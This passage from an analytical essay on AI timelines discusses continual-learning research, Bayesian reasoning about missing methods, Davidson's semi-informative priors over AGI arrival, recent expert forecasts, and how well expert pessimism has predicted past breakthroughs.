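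Google researchers proposed "nested learning", in which different parts of a network change at different speeds, so that some parts keep information longer than the context does but less permanently than ordinary weights do. Their test models, with up to 1.3 billion weights, predicted text better than standard models of the same size. Another group, including researchers at Stanford and Nvidia, had a model with three billion weights keep training on a long text as it read. This model benefited from longer texts as much as a standard model did and ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens, but it was much worse at finding a particular detail in the text. It also carried nothing over from one text to the next.

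These results show that a language model's weights can take in new information after training with little damage to old knowledge. None of the experiments came near Patel's standard of an assistant that has worked for the same person for six months. They used small models and mostly tested facts or text prediction, whereas Patel wants the model to acquire judgement.

Sutton thinks forgetting is "totally curable". In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he proposes giving every weight its own learning speed, so that a new example changes only a few weights. This would not be enough in the small network above, because holding the first weight still would protect the old answer but prevent the new one. He also proposes continually adding new units with random weights and using training to identify the useful ones. If one of these units happens to switch on only when the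 second input is 0, giving it a weight of 2 raises the answer for (1, 0) from 1 to 3 and leaves the answer for (1, 1) at 2.

Sutton and colleagues published a version of the second idea, called continual backpropagation, in Nature in 2024. But their experiments mainly studied how a network trained on thousands of tasks in turn gradually becomes worse at learning new ones, so they are weaker evidence about forgetting. Javed, Sutton's former student, adds that nobody could apply these methods to an existing language model, because the network has to learn its learning speeds from the beginning. A full test would therefore require training a large model from scratch.

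### What companies say they have

Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to put these ideas together, and Sutton hopes to have a much better form of continual learning within a couple of years. They were speaking to investors, so they had a reason to sound confident. Another start-up, Engram, says on its website that its models "are always training", according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. That description doesn't show how much the models improve or whether they keep their old skills. Jessy Lin, who led Meta's promising and recently published work on memory slots, is one of Engram's founders, and the company may have reasons not to publish her next method.

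One product does learn from use in a limited way. Javed says the company Cursor updates the model that suggests code to programmers as they type. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from thousands of users or more and makes one update from the whole batch. A large, varied batch causes less forgetting than a single example, but someone who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data. Javed calls the problem "absolutely an algorithmic gap" because most users have only their own stream of experience to offer.

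### Long context, notes and retraining

The second step in the argument that language models will not replace workers soon is that they cannot do the job if they cannot learn continually. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he doubted continual learning was necessary, though he thought nobody knew yet. He suggested that learning from the text in the context window, without any change to the weights, might be enough.

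Patel had seen this kind of learning. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraph and showed it the result, its next paragraph was often good, but the improvement disappeared at the end of the session. A longer context would preserve the improvement. If a job produces 30,000 tokens a day, a window of 15 million tokens could hold 500 days of work, which is more than most people need to learn a job.

Storing that much takes a lot of memory. Patel calculates that Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta with 70 billion weights, keeps about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context, so 15 million tokens would take 4.8 terabytes for a single user. The model's weights hold only about 0.07 bits for each token it saw in training, some 35 million times less. This difference may be why models make better use of their context than of their training data, and it also shows how much memory a method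 of moving experience into the weights would save. Karpathy notes that newer models have begun to read only selected parts of a long context, which reduces computation but does not prove that they will find the right parts.

A simpler substitute for continual learning is to have the model write notes. Programming assistants already summarise a long session and continue from the summary. Patel found that his assistant often undid an improvement afterwards, because the summary had left out the reason for it. He expects notes to work worse outside programming, where people write down less of what they know.

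Companies could also retrain a model often. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied under Patel's essay that laboratories might add a round of training every week, and later every day, using data from the model's own work. He expected crude versions first and better ones soon after. He gave even odds of flexible continual learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, mainly because he thinks AI will be speeding up research by then. The two men disagree about how fast new methods arrive, and the present lack of a method does not settle that disagreement.

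Ryan Greenblatt, who had used GPT-4o to solve ARC puzzles by writing programs, also replied to Patel. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. On this view, current models can already learn in essentially the same way, but they are worse than people at judging their own work and need many more examples. Both weaknesses are shrinking. He suspects that ordinary further training with some reinforcement learning would already solve Patel's transcript problem, but that nobody sells it in an easy-to-use form. He also thinks that current models fail at most useful tasks for other reasons, such as getting confused during long pieces of work.

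The substitutes are therefore most convincing for work that is mostly text and has checkable results. For the editor who has to learn an audience's taste, the evidence so far is mainly Patel's experience with the models of early 2025.

### Erdil's case for starting from the task

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues against basing long-range forecasts on what AI systems can do now. He thinks such extrapolation works for tasks they already do with some competence, but works badly for tasks they cannot do at all. He reproduces a 2016 table of AI's abilities that mentions neither programming nor answering questions, which people now regard as central. He recommends asking how hard the task is, and using the human brain as an existence proof of what it takes.

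Erdil estimates that a system able to match the brain needs no more than these resources:

- 10¹⁵ operations per second while running
- 10²⁴ operations for training, about what a brain performs in 30 years
- the amount of data a person encounters in a lifetime
- a learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes (a bound he bases on the size of the genome) that takes far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations to find (a bound he bases on how much useful computation physics would have allowed during evolution)

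He thinks developers have the first three for most tasks and lack only the algorithm. To estimate when they will find it, he assumes the computing needed for the search is equally likely to fall in any power of ten between what they have already used and 10⁴⁵ operations. If they have used 10³⁰ and increase the total a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover three of the remaining 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance. Starting from 10²⁶, the lowest figure he considers plausible, gives 16%. He halves the 20% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

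Erdil estimates the chance of human-level AI and does not discuss continual learning by name. But if human-level AI requires continual learning, then continual learning by 2030 must be at least as likely as human-level AI by then. The calculation's weakest part is counting all computing as part of the search. Developers use most of it to train and run models with algorithms they already have, and they learn little about different algorithms from doing so. On the other hand, researchers who understand what they are looking for may need far less computing than evolution did. The estimate is very rough, but it doesn't treat the lack of a published method as evidence of a long wait.

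### How much the missing method shows

Brains learn continually, so continual learning is possible. The remaining question is whether existing tools and theory are enough to build a machine that does it. Let X be a language model, built with only those tools and theory, that learns a white-collar job over several months about as well as a person and keeps its older skills. Nobody had publicly shown such a system by early October 2026.

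The discovery chance, d, might be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Researchers have known about forgetting since 1989, and a solution would be worth a great deal of money. But most work on the problem used small networks. Karpathy describes working at OpenAI on an agent that operated web pages with a mouse and keyboard. It failed because it almost never did anything that earned a reward, yet similar agents now work because developers build them on top of language models. Attempts at continual learning may likewise have come too early. Greenblatt adds that developers have had easier improvements to make elsewhere, so they may not have tried very hard.

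A reasonable range for the publication chance, u, is 0.3 to 0.8, counting a product release as publication. Patel expects competition to make laboratories release any advance quickly, even in a broken form. Laboratories have often kept the methods behind their products secret, but a product alone would show that X is attainable. A laboratory might still hold back an advance for safety. Amodei has suggested that avoiding continual learning might be one way to make AI systems safe.

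The laboratories pay other companies to build practice environments in which models rehearse skills such as using a web browser or Excel. Patel argues in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that this would be pointless if models were soon to learn on the job. The spending is therefore some further evidence that no laboratory has a working method in secret, but customers may want a model that can use Excel on its first day even if it could learn on the job.

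The retrieval chance, r, is high for a product, since almost everyone in the field would hear of it. It is lower for a paper, because readers could not tell if one of the small experiments of 2025 already contained a method that would work in a large model, just as few people saw before 1986 what backpropagation could do. A range of 0.6 to 0.95 for r allows for this.

d·u·r is 0.05 with all three at the low end and 0.53 with all three at the high end. The table gives the probability that X is attainable with existing means, for three priors.

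| Prior | All three factors low | All three factors high |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29% | 17% |
| 50% | 49% | 32% |
| 70% | 69% | 52% |

The missing method is thus some evidence that existing means are not enough, but even at the high end, a person who started at 70% would still be slightly above even odds. The choice of prior matters about as much as everything known about the search. Someone persuaded by Sutton's reason for thinking that language models are the wrong kind of system will start low, and someone persuaded by Greenblatt will start high.

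The answer also depends on how good the learning has to be. In December 2025, Patel predicted on Dwarkesh Podcast that in 2026 laboratories would release something they called continual learning, that it would be real progress, and that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. Cursor's batch updates can count as an example under a looser standard, but no system meets Patel's stricter standard of human-level learning.

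The best test would compare two copies of a model after six months in the same job. One would have updated its weights as it worked, and the other would have only the notes and past documents. If the first did clearly better and still passed its old tests, the method would no longer be missing. If both did as well as an experienced employee, the method would matter much less. A smaller test would repeat the memory-slot experiment in a model a hundred times as large, with thousands of successive updates. If several laboratories tried that seriously and reported that forgetting returned, d should be set near the top of its range, and the doubts about existing means would be better founded. If laboratories suddenly stopped buying practice environments, that would be evidence against both conclusions.

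## How much a run of failures should lower a forecast

Researchers have been trying to build AGI for even longer than they have worked on continual learning. The field of AI began with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and people often cite the decades of failure since then as a reason to think AGI is still far away. The formula in the first section shows how such failure affects the probability that AGI is attainable. Forecasting a date also requires knowing how much each further year without AGI should lower the chance of getting it the following year.

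A run of failures should lower a forecast only if the forecaster was unsure how likely each attempt was to succeed, because the failures are then evidence that the chance is small. If the chance is already known, the forecast should stay the same. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 still has a 1 in 20 chance on the next roll, even after 60 failures.

### Laplace's rule of succession

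The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also applies to events that have never happened. Suppose AGI has the same chance p of arriving each year, and p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

One can imitate this by drawing a random number p between 0 and 1, then drawing another number each year and counting the year as a success if the new number is below p. After n failures, p is the lowest of the n + 1 numbers drawn. Next year's number is equally likely to take any of the n + 2 ranks among them, and it is a success only if it is the lowest, so the chance of success next year is 1/(n + 2).

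The chance of failing again next year is therefore (n + 1)/(n + 2). If that year also ends in failure, the chance of failing the year after is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Most of the terms cancel when we multiply these fractions, so the chance of failing in all of the next m years is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), applied the rule to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He counted 64 failed years up to 2020 and asked about the 16 years to the end of 2036. The chance of failing in all 16 is 65/81, so the chance of success is 16/81, or about 20%. (His printed calculation has one factor too many, but still comes to about 20%.)

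Davidson did not believe this figure, because Laplace's rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year. Somebody using it at Dartmouth in 1956 would have seen a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, or 99% if they had counted in months instead of years. The unit stops mattering after many failures, so counting in months also gives 20% for the period to 2036. But 64 failures have only partly corrected the rule's excessive initial optimism.

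The same mistake appears in the popular rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Davidson gives the example of a building that went up a month ago. Nobody should expect it to be demolished next month, because we already know that most buildings last much longer.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson's own version replaces the even odds with something more realistic. It has four inputs:

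- The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success on the first attempt. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes, v, controls how fast failures lower that chance. A higher number means more confidence in the first estimate. Laplace's rule sets it at 1, as if the forecaster had already seen one imaginary success.
- The start date is when failures begin to count.
- The trial definition is what counts as one attempt, such as a year of work or a certain increase in computing power.

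After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + n/v), where 1/N is the chance on the first trial and v is the number of virtual successes. If the first-trial chance is 1/100 and there is one virtual success, 100 failures halve the chance to 1/200. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that with ten virtual successes, the same failures lower it only to 1/110. With one virtual success, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(N + n + m − 1).

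Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability is 1/300 per year. After 64 years of failure, this gives a 16/379, or 4.2%, chance of success within the next 16 years, which matches his report. (Epoch AI gives the first-trial probability as 4%, apparently confusing it with this result.) The same formula can be used to calculate how much the failures lower the forecast.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 16 years | Chance in the next 16 years after 64 failures |
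|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

At Davidson's best guess, 64 years of failure lower the forecast by less than one percentage point, because someone who expected a long wait from the start learns little from waiting. People who reason this way and now give AGI a 1.5% chance over 16 years must have started at about 1.6%, even if they say their forecast is low because everyone has failed so far. The failures should lower optimists' forecasts more, since anyone who once thought AGI would be easy should have changed their mind by now.

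### Where 1 in 300 comes from

To choose the first-trial probability, Davidson compared AGI with four groups of achievements. He thought the most relevant group was ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was trying to build. His 11 successful examples took a median of 75 years, but the list left out projects that failed. After allowing for this, he suggested 1/50 as an optimistic figure and 1/300 as a conservative one. The conservative figure gives a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years.

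He used two of the other groups to set upper limits. He reasoned that history contains perhaps two developments that changed work and society as much as AGI would, so the yearly chance should be below about 1/130. He also noted that scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies, and that a high yearly chance for each would mean implausibly many successes every decade. From the fourth group, mathematical conjectures, he got an estimate of about 1/170. He called all these arguments weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

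The forecast rises if trials measure research effort instead of time. One of Davidson's definitions counts a trial whenever the total amount of AI research ever done grows by 1%. He assumed that the total normally grows by 4.3% a year in a scientific field but was growing by about 11% a year in AI. Each calendar year of AI research then contains as many trials as about two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years of failure count as about 160 and the next 16 years as about 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is roughly 40/499, or 8%. Faster growth increases both the past failures and the future attempts, but when the first-trial probability is low, the future attempts matter more.

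He also counted a trial whenever the computing power used to train the largest AI system grew by 1%, which gave about 15%. That figure depends on a forecast of spending, and he cautiously assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that.

Davidson combined these versions, giving a weight of 30% to each of the three trial definitions and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and about 20% by 2100. The 2036 estimate was 1% when he made pessimistic choices for several inputs at once and 18% when he made optimistic ones.

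### If AGI might be impossible

All the versions without that last 10% imply that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep trying. Davidson therefore also tested a version in which the forecaster starts with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible and raises it as failures accumulate.

The single-update formula applies here too, with d·u·r replaced by the chance that AGI would have arrived within 64 years if it is possible. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, that chance is 64/363, or about 18%. Its failure to arrive raises the probability that AGI is impossible from 20% to 23%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is then 3.2% instead of 4.2%.

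A forecaster who began with a first-trial probability of 1/10 would have been much more surprised by the failures. Their probability that AGI is impossible rises from 20% to 67%, and their probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 18% to 5.9%. So the forecasters who expected quick success have the most reason to treat the failures as evidence of impossibility. Davidson thought such a large change implausible and took it as a reason to prefer a lower first-trial probability.

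### Objections to the model

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, objected that a precise final probability hides how vague the question is and how many inputs are matters of judgement. They wanted a wider range or a deliberately imprecise probability. Davidson agrees that the choices are subjective and does not think any figure means much beyond its first digit. He has also acknowledged that knowing AGI had not arrived may have influenced his choice of first-trial probability, which would mean he counted some of the failures twice.

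Even so, the model helps show where two people disagree. If one says 1% and the other 10%, the table shows that they probably disagree about how hard AGI looked in 1956, so arguing about the years since then will not settle much.

The economist Robin Hanson, another reviewer, thought the model left out too much. In its simplest form, the model gives AGI a higher chance of arriving in the first year than in any later one, while a real project may have almost no chance of success at first and a much better chance after the groundwork is done. Hanson would trust such a model more for estimating a median date than for estimating a small chance of early arrival, which is what Davidson mainly used it for.

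Davidson tested a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so the yearly chance of success starts near zero, rises to a peak and slowly declines. When he set this version and the original to give the same chance of success within 100 years, their yearly chances differed by less than a factor of two after about 50 years. But this agreement depends on the forecaster having no idea how many steps remain. Using Laplace's rule for each unsolved part, Davidson calculated a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if one part remained, 4% if two independent parts did, and 0.8% if three did.

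Multiplying together the chances of gaining each of three missing abilities can give a very low forecast, but the calculation is right only if progress on each ability is independent of progress on the others. Language models improved at translation, programming and commonsense reasoning together because all three benefited from the same training method and increase in computing power.

The model's most serious omission is partial progress. It accounts for the failure to build AGI so far and the effort people have put in, but not for what AI systems can do. With the first-trial probability at 1/300, counting the six years from 2020 to 2026 as six more failures lowers the yearly chance of AGI slightly, from 1/364 to 1/370. Yet during those years, AI systems went from scoring zero on Chollet's puzzles to solving nearly all of the original set.

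Ignoring the state of the technology can also make a forecast too high. In 2021, someone could have judged from existing systems that AGI would not arrive before the end of 2025. Davidson calculated that ruling out those years would lower his central estimate from 8% to 4.6%. He responds to both problems by treating the model's estimate as a starting point, which people should adjust using whatever else they know. That is reasonable, but when the other evidence is strong, the starting point may hardly affect the final forecast.

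### Forecasts made in 2026

Forecasters who do use evidence about current systems now expect AGI much sooner than Davidson's model implies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These forecasts use a demanding definition of AGI, which must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

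Taken together, the experts' answers suggest about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. This figure is rough because it multiplies the median answers to two questions. According to Epoch AI, Davidson's central estimate for 2050 was about 11%. The experts' definition of AGI also differs from Davidson's, but it is not obviously easier to meet, so the gap probably reflects what people have seen AI systems do.

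The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, forecasts an earlier milestone called the Automated Coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli moved his forecast by a similar amount. In a later update, the group reported that its forecasts had shortened slightly again.

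A date of 2028 for the Automated Coder is compatible with a date of 2050 for AGI, because a system could replace programmers and still be unable to do the work of a lawyer or a teacher. But the two groups may disagree about how quickly the Automated Coder would lead to AGI, since Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect automated programming to speed up AI research.

The AI Futures Project bases its model partly on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a programming task can be, in human working time, before AI systems usually fail at it. Davidson left out this kind of partial progress. But a trend can continue for years without reaching the goal. If AI systems need continual learning to do a job, for example, steady improvement on separate tasks might not be enough. A run of failures is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, and a run of successes on easier tasks is stronger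 evidence only if the remaining difficulties are of the same sort.

### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

To judge how often "nobody will manage it soon" turns out to be right, we need a list of problems thought to be out of reach, compiled without favoring the surprising ones. The closest thing is a study by the research group AI Impacts, which Bergal describes in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*. The group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when mathematicians posed and settled them, and updated the list in 2020. It estimated the share still open at each age with a standard method that also counts each unsettled conjecture for as long as it has been open. The results fit a half-life of 117 years.

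That means about a 0.6% chance of a solution in any one year. A forecast that nobody will settle a given conjecture within ten years will be right about 94% of the time, and the same forecast for 50 years will be right about 74% of the time. A person could make the ten-year forecast without knowing any mathematics, so experts who make it deserve little credit when it comes true.

A half-life also implies that a conjecture open for 200 years is as likely to be settled next year as one open for 20. Under Laplace's rule, the older one should have a much lower chance. Perhaps mathematicians' tools improve fast enough to offset the fact that the easier problems are solved first. But selection could also produce this pattern. A conjecture settled within a year or two may never become famous enough for Wikipedia, and omitting such conjectures would make the early success rate look too low.

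Bergal warns of several such biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody eventually solved it, and conjectures may be more notable for being hard. There is also little data on very old problems. The figures include any solution, whether a proof or a counterexample, so they don't measure how often a missing construction turns out to exist. A proof that no such construction is possible confirms an argument from missing methods, but it still counts as a solution.

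The data also come from a time when only people were solving these problems. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), OpenAI announced on 1 August that its then unreleased model Astra had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three more of Erdős's problems. Noga Alon said such models were "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". The problems AI has solved are not a random sample, and many are less famous than those on Wikipedia, so nobody can yet calculate a new half-life from them. But a forecaster who used the old half-life for the next ten years would be assuming that the new tools make no difference.

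### Forecasts of early success

Technology forecasts are harder to count, because people rarely write down a complete list in advance. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener did in 1967, naming 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright reported that a panel had judged fewer than half to have arrived on time, though in computing and communications about 80% had. This measures how often experts were too optimistic. A similar count of things they said could not be done would be useful. Davidson proposed testing his method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but left that to future research.

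AI researchers have often been too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years for a computer to beat the reigning champion in a match. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years.

Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiology is a more interesting mistake because he did have a method. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or possibly ten. Nine years later hospitals were still hiring radiologists. Hinton told the New York Times that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

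Neural networks could already learn to recognise some diseases in scans when Hinton spoke. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, compare them with the patient's history, discuss the results with other doctors and carry out procedures. Hospitals need evidence that a system works on their own patients and machines, and somebody has to take responsibility for its mistakes. Hinton treated a method for part of the job as a method for all of it. Newcomb made the opposite mistake about flight, but both men judged when the technology would arrive by how much of the method they could see.

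### Yudkowsky's essay and the forgotten verdicts

In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that we learn very little about when AGI will arrive from experts who call it distant. He thought their forecasts mostly express the feeling of not seeing how to build it, and that this feeling is the same whether success is 50 years away or two. His examples included Wilbur Wright's pessimism about powered flight in 1901 and Enrico Fermi's about a nuclear chain reaction in 1939.

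Yudkowsky gave two reasons why the feeling is a poor guide to the date. The date depends on what the best-informed people know, and most experts are not among them. It also depends on future tools, while people judge difficulty by the tools they have now. He estimated that a computer science graduate in 2017 could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

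He also cited a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers in which the wording of the question changed the answer by 77 years. One group gave a median of 44 years until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Another group, asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, gave 121 years. Yudkowsky took the difference as a sign that the researchers were not working from any real model of progress. A reader suggested instead that the second group, which had first given dates for several particular occupations, may have felt obliged to put "all occupations" well after the hardest of them.

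The obvious objection to his historical examples is that people remember the verdicts that proved wrong and forget the ones that proved right. Kolmogorov's conjecture about multiplication is famous because a student refuted it within a week. People who doubted in 1970 that fusion power stations would be running by 2000 were right, but they are rarely mentioned. A list of experts who were wrong just before a breakthrough therefore cannot show how often experts are wrong, nor can a list of failed optimists such as Simon and Hinton show how often optimists are wrong.

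Yudkowsky partly anticipated this. He accepted that people had also called flight decades away when it really was, but he claimed they would have said so whether or not it was. An example with invented numbers shows how both he and his critics can be right.

Suppose that 6% of hard problems are solved within ten years, which is close to the figure for conjectures. Suppose also that experts say "not within ten years" for 95% of the problems that won't be solved in that time and for 80% of those that will. Hearing this verdict should then lower our forecast of success from 6% to 5%. The experts are right 95% of the time when they give it, yet we learn almost nothing from them. A collection of their famous mistakes is evidence for the 80% figure, but it doesn't show that the verdict is wrong more than 5% of the time.

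Now suppose the same experts judge in the same way in a field where half of the hard problems are solved within ten years. Their verdict lowers the chance of a solution only from 50% to 46%, so they will be wrong almost half the time. Experts who earned a good record while a field was moving slowly may therefore make many mistakes once it speeds up, even if their judgement is no worse.

Finding out which situation a field is in requires recording the verdicts before anyone knows how they will turn out. Yudkowsky tried this on a small scale at a conference where most of a panel of well-known AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. One of the two who answered said that a robot would not be able to put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other said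 that no system would reach 80% or 90% on sentences like the one about the trophy and the suitcase, when the best systems scored between 50% and 60%. A language model reached about 90% in 2019, so the second forecast seems to have been right by only a matter of months.
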